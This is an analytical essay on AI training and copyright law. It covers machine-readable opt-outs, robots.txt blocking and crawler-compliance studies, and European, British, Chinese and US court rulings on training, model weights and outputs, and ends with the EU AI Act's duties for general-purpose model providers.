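In a case about one photograph, German courts examined Article 4's requirement that an opt-out for online works be machine-readable. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sold pictures through a stock agency whose website terms forbade automated programs to download or scrape them. In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit association, was assembling LAION-5B, a free collection of more than five billion links to images, each with a text description. LAION's software downloaded every image to check that it matched its description, but LAION published only the links and descriptions. Kneschke sued over the download of his picture.

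The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION in September 2024. It held that the copying fell under Germany's version of Article 3, which covers scientific research and does not let owners opt out. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were an opt-out, but they leaned towards accepting ordinary language as machine-readable, since AI models can now understand it. They thought the answer should depend on the technology available at the time of the copying.

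The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result on 10 December 2025 and held that LAION could also rely on the commercial exception, because the agency's terms were not a valid opt-out. It found that Kneschke had not shown that in 2021 a program could have recognised such a sentence as a refusal and acted on it automatically. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

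Both courts judged the terms by the technology of 2021, so the same wording might count as an opt-out against today's crawlers. Advocate General Szpunar reasoned similarly in his November 2026 opinion on the *Like Company* case. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he accepted robots.txt and Google-Extended as common ways to opt out, and thought terms of use could suffice if current crawlers understand them reliably.

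Much depends on what "reliably" requires. A large language model can read a page of terms, but a developer would have to run one over the terms of millions of sites, in dozens of languages, and it would sometimes misread them. If only robots.txt and similar codes count, people who do not control a server cannot opt out themselves. Kneschke was in this position because the agency ran the website and wrote both its terms and its robots.txt.

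The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs, and the European Commission is trying to settle by agreement which methods they should have to recognise. It consulted on this until 23 January 2026. CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026), a law firm's note from February, lists the next steps as workshops with owners and developers, then a published list of agreed protocols, which the Commission would revise at least every two years. In November, Szpunar still described common standards as on their way.

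### How many sites refuse

The standard historical measurement is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), which tracked changes in robots.txt files and terms of service across about 14,000 web domains that supply three well-known training collections. In the year to 2024, owners used robots.txt to put about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a collection Google built from Common Crawl, entirely off limits. Among the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, the share was 28 per cent. When the researchers counted restrictions in terms of service, the share of all C4 text was 45 per cent.

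The Hamburg courts had to decide whether ordinary sentences count as opt-outs. If they do, owners had withdrawn 45 per cent of the collection by 2024. If only robots.txt counts, they had withdrawn 5 per cent, and the rest was still available to commercial miners in the EU.

News publishers have gone furthest in opting out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025, against 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to more reputable news than misinformation, which gives it a commercial reason either to pay for licences or to disobey.

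FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the *Financial Times*, later examined 70 large publishers and found that 60 restricted at least one AI crawler and 57 fully blocked at least one. But 39 fully blocked GPTBot and only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot. Many of these publishers therefore object to training but still want ChatGPT to send them readers.

| Measurement | Sample | What it counts | Result |
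|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | About 14,000 domains used in training collections | Text in C4 that robots.txt puts fully off limits | About 5% overall, 28% of key sources |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news sites | Sites that disallow at least one AI crawler | 23% in September 2023, nearly 60% in May 2025 |
| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers | Publishers that restrict at least one AI crawler | 60 of 70 |
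| Thunderbit | 10,000 most visited sites, 2026 | Sites whose robots.txt restricts AI | 19% to 23% in every size band |
| specification.website | 668,523 sites, September 2026 | Sites with robots.txt rules for AI crawlers | 13% |

Blocking rates for the web as a whole are much lower than for the press, and less certain. Thunderbit, which sells scraping software, found no more restriction among the 100 biggest sites than among those ranked between 5,000 and 10,000. The website specification.website gives a figure of 13 per cent, from an HTTP Archive survey of the web, but this may include sites that name AI crawlers to let them in. Thunderbit found 108 sites that explicitly allow GPTBot, including *The Verge* and *The Atlantic*. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from Zyte, another scraping company, gives the highest figure for the web as a whole. Its ratios of blocking to allowing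 are more informative. Five sites block GPTBot for every one that allows it by name, and for ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, the ratio is 17 to 1.

These figures cannot be combined into one trend, because a count of websites gives a village football club the same weight as *The New York Times*, while Longpre and colleagues weighted each site by how much text it supplies. A training set loses far more when the newspaper opts out than when the club does.

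### Whether crawlers obey

Measuring whether crawlers comply is harder, because it requires server logs showing who requested which page. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues (2025) used logs from their own institution's websites. They changed the robots.txt instructions in controlled experiments and tracked for 40 days how visitors responded, including 130 bots that identified themselves. Bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the robots.txt file.

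This study has the best design of those here because the researchers changed the rule themselves and compared the same bots before and after. But it covers only one institution, and a university's pages may attract different visitors from a newspaper's.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, has broader data but also a commercial interest in the findings. In its quarterly *State of the Bots* reports, the share of AI bot requests that went to pages disallowed by robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Some of the increase may come from fetchers like ChatGPT-User, which open a page at a user's request. Their operators can argue that these visits are closer to browsing than to crawling, and the visits may contribute nothing to training.

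Neither source shows that robots.txt is useless, or that it is enough, as the companies imply. Companies that publish the names of their training crawlers have the most to lose if they are caught ignoring it. Operators of anonymous scrapers lose nothing, because a site owner who sees an unfamiliar visitor in the log usually cannot tell who sent it. Archives and datasets from these scrapers can then reach developers who broke no rules themselves.

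The new training signal will make compliance harder to check. When a site forbids crawling, its server log shows whether a bot requested the page anyway. A site that uses only Kelley's signal lets the bot fetch the page but asks the company running it not to train on the content, so the log will look the same whether or not the company complies.

### When everyone complies and the work is still in the training set

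Suppose the newspaper publishes an investigation on 2 March 2026, when its robots.txt still allows every crawler. CCBot collects the article on 20 March, and it goes into Common Crawl's archive. On 1 June the newspaper adds rules disallowing all AI crawlers. CCBot returns on 10 June, reads the new file and collects no articles. In September a developer downloads the spring archive, and in October trains a model on the article.

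Each crawler obeyed the rules it found. The newspaper's opt-out applies only to visits after 1 June, and by then someone else already had the copy that mattered. C4 is a large-scale example, since Google made it from pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. Restricting a site in 2023 or 2024 removed nothing from the copies already in circulation.

EU law is less clear. The copy from March was lawful, since there was no opt-out to respect. But the developer makes new copies when it downloads the archive in September and again when it trains in October, and Article 4 sets no date by which the owner must opt out. If the date of the latest copy counts, the developer has to check the newspaper's current rules before it trains, which is the repeated checking that OpenAI complained of to the British government. If the date of the crawl counts, the newspaper opted out too late. Illyes and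 Thomson's draft fits the crawl-date reading better, because it attaches a preference to a page when a crawler obtains it.

Now suppose the newspaper had blocked every AI crawler from its first day online. On 5 June a reader copies the whole article into a forum on another website, whose robots.txt allows all crawlers. GPTBot visits the forum on 12 June and copies the article.

A robots.txt file applies only to the host that publishes it, so GPTBot has broken no instruction by collecting the article from the forum. Under EU law an opt-out applies to the work, so the newspaper can argue that its refusal covers the article wherever it appears. The crawler, however, cannot tell that the text came from a newspaper. The forum lets crawlers in, but that does not amount to permission from the author. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server,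 and may not reflect the wishes of whoever made the content.

Lawful access is also doubtful when the developer's copy came from a forum where a member had pasted the article. Szpunar would bar developers from using obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, but a forum where one member pasted an article is not obviously illegal. Of the available opt-out signals, only a registry could have reached the developer, because metadata is lost when an article is pasted as plain text.

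### What blocking data cannot reveal

A robots.txt file is a public record of what an owner wants. Even a complete history of these files would not show what is in training sets, because owners cannot see which archives a developer used, which copies it found elsewhere or what it filtered out before training. The Hungarian publisher Like Company faced this problem in court. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had used the publisher's articles to train Gemini. Szpunar pointed instead to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires providers to publish.

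Blocking data are even weaker evidence of where developers train their models. A server's log records the internet address of each machine that requests a page, which may indicate roughly where the first copy was made, but the developer can then send the data to another country for training. Most studies of robots.txt do not use logs.

Opt-outs would push a developer abroad for the data itself only if it obeyed them on European servers and ignored them elsewhere. The newspaper publishes one robots.txt file for the whole world, which can withdraw permission in the EU but has no legal force in Singapore. A company that honours the file everywhere gets no extra data by training in Singapore. OpenAI's October promise appears to commit it to honouring opt-outs everywhere, since it sets no territorial limit. A company that ignores the file everywhere already has the data and would move only to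 reduce its legal risk. To detect whether a company obeys opt-outs only in Europe, researchers would have to compare its crawling and filtering across countries, which none of these studies did.

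## What courts have decided about training abroad, model weights and outputs

A company that trains abroad to lower its legal risk is relying on courts at home and wherever it has customers not to hold it liable for that training. Copyright owners in Britain, Germany and Hungary have tested this by suing over models that developers trained elsewhere. They have challenged the copying during training, the model weights, and the answers, songs and pictures that users receive. The courts have treated these three very differently.

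### Copying in another country

The photo licensing company Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, the image generator Stability released in 2022. Its main claim was that Stability had copied its pictures for training. British copyright covers only copying in the UK, so Getty had to show that at least some of the copying happened there. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty withdrew the claim during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence of any training or development in the UK.

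Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore never decided whether training infringes British copyright. When she later gave permission to appeal on another point, she added wording to that effect to her order, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Neither side can cite her judgment of 4 November 2025 as authority on training inside the UK. Getty lost this part of the case for lack of proof, and only after most of the trial, because the best evidence of where an AI company ran its computers is the company's own records.

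The Hungarian publisher Like Company had even less evidence against Google, which was one reason Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice to declare the training questions inadmissible. His other reason applies only to news publishers. The company relies on the press publishers' right, which the EU created in 2019 to cover the "online use" of press publications, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use. The company told the court that it claims no copyright in the articles, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). A novelist with evidence of copying could therefore bring the training questions back to the court.

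Szpunar discussed those questions anyway, to assist the judges, and began with whether EU law can protect owners against training outside the Union. He cautions in the introduction to *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional, and that he may refine them in later cases. This part of his non-binding opinion therefore carries less weight than the rest.

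At the hearing on 10 March 2026, Google accepted that Hungarian law governs a claim for protection in Hungary. It argued that this law cannot apply to copying done in another country, and that a court must therefore examine training and answers separately. Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex who followed the hearing, thinks Google is right and that *Getty* supports its argument.

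If the judges adopt Szpunar's view that EU law generally permits training, where training takes place will matter less. A developer that respects opt-outs and avoids obviously illegal sources would have no copyright reason to leave Europe. Training abroad would help only developers that want to use works their owners have withheld.

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled on training abroad. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, had sued Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from short text prompts. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, Suno did not dispute that it had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, including six compositions in GEMA's repertoire, such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, which meant bypassing a barrier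 that stops people from downloading recordings they can play.

The judges first had to establish jurisdiction over a claim about American conduct. They relied on a German statute that allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer in any court with jurisdiction over one of them. They found that Suno had also infringed in Germany, so the statute let GEMA add the American copying to that claim.

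The judges then applied American law to the copying, because EU rules on applicable law required it. Suno asked for an expert on American law, but the judges refused and researched the statute and cases themselves. They found that Suno's downloads, format conversions and back-ups were all copies under the US Copyright Act, and that Suno had failed to prove fair use.

The judges found that none of the four fair-use factors helped Suno. Its model had memorised songs and could regenerate them, so they did not consider the use transformative, meaning that it did not give the works a new purpose. They treated Suno's evasion of YouTube's barrier as bad faith. The songs were highly creative, and Suno had copied them whole. Its outputs were available on a free tier and could substitute for the originals, and the judges held that Suno had to disprove market harm.

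The Suno case is close to Peukert's hypothetical, in which a developer trains in Japan and serves customers in Europe, except that Suno trained in the United States. A European court agreed to hear the claim and, as Peukert expected, applied the law of the place of training. By the same reasoning, a Munich court would judge training in Singapore under Singapore's statute, which expressly allows copying for machine learning. A developer can therefore still gain by training in a country whose law clearly permits it. The United States offers less certainty because fair use depends on the facts, and a foreign judge may weigh them differently from an American one.

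The ruling is narrow in other ways. Only collecting societies can use the statute, so a photographer or novelist could not sue alone under it, and at least one infringement must have taken place in Germany. The judges did not address whether an American court would recognise or enforce an order against acts in the United States. Suno can appeal, and Conventus Law expects it to challenge the ruling on foreign training.

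### Whether the weights are a copy

Getty had a second claim that did not depend on where the training took place. British law prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work if the person doing so has reason to believe that it is one. A thing made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. The rule works well for physical goods such as pirated books, and it is the closest British copyright law comes to the patent rule on imported products.

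Getty argued that the rule covered the weights of Stable Diffusion because making them in the UK would have infringed the copyright in its photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If Getty had won, copyright owners could have enforced British training standards against any model brought into the country, wherever it was trained.

Mrs Justice Smith agreed that the "article" in the statute can be intangible, so a file of weights can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must be, or contain, a reproduction of the work, and Stable Diffusion's weights do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, she did not think it was enough that the copies were made at the same time as the model.

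In practice, according to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, a company may import a model into the UK if it was trained abroad and its weights do not store copies of the owner's works. When the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, she said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally.

Getty argues on appeal that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot revive the training claim Getty abandoned.

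Even a win for Getty might do little about training abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, points out that Stability brings weights into the UK only through the downloadable version of its model. The weights behind the web version stay on foreign servers and customers receive only pictures, so the web version would presumably not infringe. A developer could then avoid the rule by withdrawing the downloadable model and selling access from abroad. Such a ruling would discourage companies from publishing weights but would not make them change how they train.

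One week after the *Getty* judgment, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in *GEMA v OpenAI*. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that the case concerned song lyrics by nine German authors. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple requests. The judges concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that fixing them in the weights is itself an act of copying. The judgment was open to appeal.

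The same chamber extended this reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*. It held that a model memorises a work when the weights retain at least part of its content, even inexactly, beyond the general patterns that training normally extracts. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of the song although it discards sounds that people cannot hear. Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1 per cent of its training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the weights held six songs, and studies have found that models retain works they meet often during training.

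The English and German courts disagree less than their results suggest. Getty did not need to argue that the weights held its photographs, and Mrs Justice Smith proceeded on the basis that they did not. The Munich judges saw outputs that matched particular works. Under both approaches, weights that retain a work can be a copy of it, which is also the U.S. Copyright Office's view. The London appeal is about weights that retain no works.

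GEMA used the outputs of Suno's software to infer what the model's weights contained. It prompted the software with lyrics, a style and a title, but no melody, and ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The judges held that the same lyrics could be set to entirely different music, so a melody that matched the original must have come from the model. They also held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the weights and the probabilities stay the same each time.

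Accidental matches do become more likely with more prompts, though. Suppose that each prompt had a one in 200 chance of producing a song that resembled the original by accident. The chance of at least one accidental match would be about 2 per cent over four prompts and about 59 per cent over 176 (1 − 0.995¹⁷⁶). A match after four prompts is therefore much stronger evidence than a match after 176, unless accidental matches are extremely rare. They probably are rare when both the melody and the structure of a whole song match, but the judges refused to appoint an expert who could have estimated how rare.

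The Munich judges held that the EU's permission for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a training collection, since mining requires them. It does not cover works memorised in the model's weights, because keeping them goes beyond analysis. The judges added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the permission does not cover training on protected works at all. Few developers could prove that their models have memorised nothing, so under this remark the permission would cover little generative AI training.

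Szpunar's opinion, issued three months later, supports the opposite view on training in general. But the Court of Justice will not resolve the conflict if it follows his advice to treat the training questions as inadmissible. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may resolve it first in the LAION case.

The location of the weights mattered in Munich as it did in London. The judges treated Suno's model as stored on servers in Germany, so its presence there counted as copying under German law. Suno denied that the model was stored there, but too late for the judges to consider. A company that kept its weights in another country could avoid that part of the ruling, but it would still face the separate finding that Suno communicated the songs to the German public by offering a model from which they could be retrieved. Under that finding, a company infringes by giving the German public access to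 such a model, even if nobody retrieves a song.

### Who answers for what the model produces

AI companies commonly argue that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. Suno said that GEMA had provoked the matching songs with 338 prompts containing the full lyrics. The Munich judges held Suno directly liable because the prompts did not specify the music, which Suno's training and infrastructure determined. A prompt that pushes the model towards a particular result might shift responsibility to the user, so future cases are likely to depend on which prompts courts treat as steering the model. The judges found that the copying took place in Germany, where users received the songs, and applied German law.

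Getty also succeeded on outputs, though under trade mark law. Some versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures bearing imitations of Getty's watermarks. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reports that the High Court held Stability liable and did not let it pass responsibility to its users. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal, and *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, notes that the company would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

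Like Company's complaint about outputs concerns dolphins. On 21 July 2023 one of its websites reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. According to Rijo, the summary described a pool measuring 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics who feared for the animals and the environment. None of this was in the article. (A rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

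In Szpunar's view, such an answer can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot bypassed a barrier or if the answer recognisably replaces the article, which even a paraphrase can do. An answer that only repeats facts does not replace the article, because the right protects the publisher's investment in the article and gives no monopoly over the news. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, the chatbot's provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

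Szpunar's opinion was favourable to Google on the facts of the case, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as bad news for the company. He thought that the dolphin summary probably did not infringe and that Google seemed to have put suitable measures in place. But he rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves its articles free to read implicitly agrees to let a chatbot use them.

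Szpunar's test leaves publishers to protect themselves partly by blocking bots. He believes this gives them a strong bargaining position, since chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Google uses the same bots for Gemini and for search, as Szpunar noted, so a publisher that blocks them risks losing readers who arrive through search, while Google can use another publisher's article. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found that 18 had no source. If Schrepel is right, a publisher may have a claim against infringing answers but still lack the bargaining power to negotiate payment for lawful ones.

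Chinese courts have also ruled on outputs, in cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that a company had infringed copyright because its image service generated images of Ultraman on request. It ordered the company to prevent such images, for example by filtering prompts, and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The owner's licensee also asked the court to have Ultraman removed from the training data. The court refused because the company had used another firm's model and done no training itself.

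A second Ultraman case concerned a platform on which users trained small add-on models on pictures they supplied and shared the models. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The Hangzhou judges favoured a tolerant approach to copying for training and a stricter one to the use of what a model produces. Under that approach, a developer would be safer training in China than offering an infringing model to Chinese customers.

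In the German and Chinese cases, the judges could rule on a model's outputs without knowing where the developer had trained it. But the remedies usually protect only particular works. The Munich injunction covers six compositions, and according to Conventus Law, it is not yet settled whether the order extends to versions of Suno's model released after v3.5 and v4.

### One act or several

At the hearing in March, Szpunar suggested that a court might have to consider the whole chain of events, from training to the model's answer, to decide where the damage occurred. He cited *Acacia*, an EU case about designs, and gave the example of a book that someone prints without permission in one country and distributes in another. Google's lawyers replied that copyright consists of separate rights, such as reproduction and communication to the public, and that a court must analyse each act under the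 right that covers it.

Guadamuz objected strongly to Szpunar's suggestion. He argues that training produces a model, which is distinct from the works and contains no copies of them "as such". He prefers the comparison of a person who reads a copy in one country, then recites or summarises it in another. If courts merged training and output into one act, they could treat statistical patterns as copies and find that an answer infringes because of how the developer trained the model, even if the answer reproduces nothing. The training may also have been lawful where it took place. And when a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question, the answer may not draw on its training data at all.

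The last two points are strong. The claim that a model contains no copies is weaker, because the Munich judges found evidence that some works remain in the weights. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded article, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes patterns rather than protected expression. They acknowledge that more empirical evidence on the technical steps would help. Guadamuz's comparison is also awkward for his argument, because a person who recites a whole poem to the public may need the author's permission.

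Szpunar's suggestion did address a real problem. If courts examine every act separately, the law of the country where the customers live may not apply to the copying that made the product possible. The Munich court dealt with this another way in *GEMA v Suno*. It examined the training, the weights, the offer of the model and the outputs as four acts, applied American law to the first and German law to the others, and found that Suno had infringed in all four. Treating the whole chain as one act might even have hurt GEMA, because the court would have had to place that act in one country and might have chosen the one where the training began.

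Relaxing the EU's targeting test for online acts is another possible way to reach foreign developers. In a dispute over the online publication of Anne Frank's manuscripts, an advocate general seemed to ask only whether people in a country could access them, according to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*. The post suggests that this approach could make copyright easier to enforce against models trained outside the EU. It would bring more foreign services under European law, though the copying during training would still have taken place abroad.

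Since Szpunar's November opinion kept training and outputs apart, Guadamuz's approach has the better prospect when the court gives judgment.

### The United States

When developers train in the United States, American judges have to decide whether the training is fair use, but not how US law applies to training abroad. The first three major fair use rulings, all from 2025, reached different results for different reasons.

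Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained an AI legal research tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. The tool was not generative, and it gave users court decisions rather than headnotes. In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas nevertheless rejected Ross's fair-use defence, mainly because Ross was using Westlaw's own material to build a competitor. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed to review the ruling before the rest of the case went ahead, and heard argument in December 2025. Ross had closed years earlier, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

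In June, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v Anthropic*, a case brought by a group of authors, that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use because the models learned from them to produce new text. He held that scanning printed books the company had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and it faced a trial over damages for the library it built from them.

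Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement. For 500,000 works, the range is $375 million to $75 billion, so the legal maximum is much higher than the settlement, which Mills calls a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. A company facing that range has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it might win on appeal.

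Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v Meta*, a case that thirteen authors had brought over its Llama models. He thought that such training would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of them copies the originals, but these authors had presented no meaningful evidence of that harm. Alsup had dismissed the same concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing authors. Chhabria's ruling left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them over a file-sharing network.

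Neither California case concerned infringing outputs. Alsup wrote that if users had seen infringing outputs, the "Authors would have a different case". The Munich judges quoted that remark when they rejected Suno's fair-use defence. A developer that relies on fair use for training therefore also has to watch what its model produces.

The three rulings come from trial judges and do not bind other courts. A ruling from the Third Circuit binds federal trial courts in Delaware, where Ross lost, and in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. A developer that chooses the United States for its copyright law is relying on unsettled law, though so far two of the three judges have accepted the defence for training itself. The developer can reduce its risk considerably by buying the books it trains on.

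### What lawsuits can establish

The table shows how far the European cases over models trained elsewhere have gone.

| Case | Training abroad | Weights | Outputs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Getty v Stability AI** (UK) | No ruling; Getty withdrew the claim | Not an infringing copy | Trade mark infringement; no copyright ruling | Getty's appeal on weights came before the Court of Appeal in November |
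| **GEMA v OpenAI** (Germany) | No ruling | Memorised lyrics are copies | OpenAI liable | First-instance judgment |
| **GEMA v Suno** (Germany) | Infringes US law | Memorised songs are copies | Suno liable | First-instance judgment, not final |
| **Like Company v Google** (EU) | Hypothetical part of the opinion | Hypothetical part of the opinion | Can infringe in two situations | Opinion given; judgment to come |

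The rulings in the outputs column should surprise developers least, because a company that serves customers in a country should expect that country's courts to judge what it serves them. The training column contains one finding of infringement, which depends on a statute that only collecting societies can use. This supports the view that moving training abroad puts it beyond most claims in the customers' country, but it does not show that companies move for that reason. No judge had to determine why Stability or Suno trained where it did, and a company's case would have looked the same whether it went to the United States for computing power or for fair use.

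Lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Getty, GEMA and Thomson Reuters could afford years of litigation, which an illustrator usually cannot. Owners also tend to sue where they can prove copying, and in Europe that has often meant works that a model reproduces. A developer whose model never repeats its training data may have copied just as much and never face a claim. Settlements also leave legal questions undecided. Anthropic's settlement ended its case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training.

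Judges are also limited to the facts before them. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged the Court of Justice to be cautious in Like Company partly because the facts in the Hungarian reference were unclear. The same caution applies more widely, since a company deciding where to train its next model has to base its plans on cases about six songs, a withdrawn claim and an article on dolphins.

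## Laws that apply at the point of sale to models trained elsewhere

Under the reasoning in *GEMA v Suno*, a developer can still escape liability by training where the law clearly permits the copying. A legislature can avoid this problem by setting a condition on the sale of the model at home instead of regulating the copying abroad, as the EU did in its AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce that condition only since August 2026, so the evidence on whether it works is still mostly legal argument.

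Suppose the newspaper from the earlier examples refuses AI training in its robots.txt file. A company copies the archive on servers in Singapore, where the file has no legal force, and trains a model there. EU copyright law does not cover that copying, but the AI Act applies once the company offers the model to customers in Germany.

### What a provider has to do

Article 53 of the Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. The article makes no exception for training outside the EU. Recital 106, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, explicitly extends the duty to training anywhere in the world,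 so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by "applying lower copyright standards". The duty begins at release, since the Act exempts models used only for research and development before then.

Article 53(1)(d) also requires the provider to publish a summary of the training data. Under the template the Commission issued in July 2025, providers list their main datasets, name their crawlers and give the period of collection. They also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. The summary would probably include a large newspaper's web address, but it would not list individual books from datasets that others compiled.

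According to Recital 107, the summary should help copyright owners enforce their rights. Buick (2025) argues in *Copyright and AI training data* that transparency can only help people enforce existing law. In the example, the newspaper would learn that the company had probably copied its archive, but the copying was lawful in Singapore. If the company had trained in the United States, the newspaper could have used the same summary in an American court and argued that the copying was not fair use. The EU's disclosure rule may therefore be most useful to owners who sue outside the EU.

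It may also change what developers write down. Buick notes that OpenAI named the main data sources for GPT-3 but described those for GPT-4 in only a phrase. A company that keeps no internal records of its training data cannot fill in the template, and Buick cites a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation reporting that many AI companies keep none for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its copyright chapter make five commitments. They will write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and apply it to every model they place on the EU market. Their crawlers will not bypass paywalls or visit sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers. The crawlers will obey robots.txt and other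 widely used machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories will also take steps against infringing outputs and name a contact for complaints from copyright owners.

The third draft had a sixth commitment, to find out about the copyright status of data crawled by others, but the experts dropped it. A signatory's commitments on crawling now cover its own crawlers and those that others run on its behalf, so an archive such as Common Crawl falls largely outside them. Quintais points out that organisations that only compile datasets also have no obligations under Article 53, because they do not provide models.

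The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. No large Chinese developer was on it. Meta had announced that it would not sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

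### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the four articles that grant these powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

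The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million, well below the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle American claims over pirated books. A start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined three quarters of its annual revenue. Losing European customers would probably hurt large developers more than the fine.

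The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects providers to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other people's models to report a provider's failings on copyright policy.

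Evidence about training data often emerges years later, in lawsuits or leaks, so the time limit for fines matters. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft EU procedural rules would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year limit, up to a total of ten years.

### Whether the Act closes the loophole

In 2024, Rättzén gave several reasons for doubting that the Act closes what he calls the "transnational data loophole", which lets developers copy works where copying is lawful and sell the resulting models where such copying is unlawful. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for model providers and the final code address some of these doubts.

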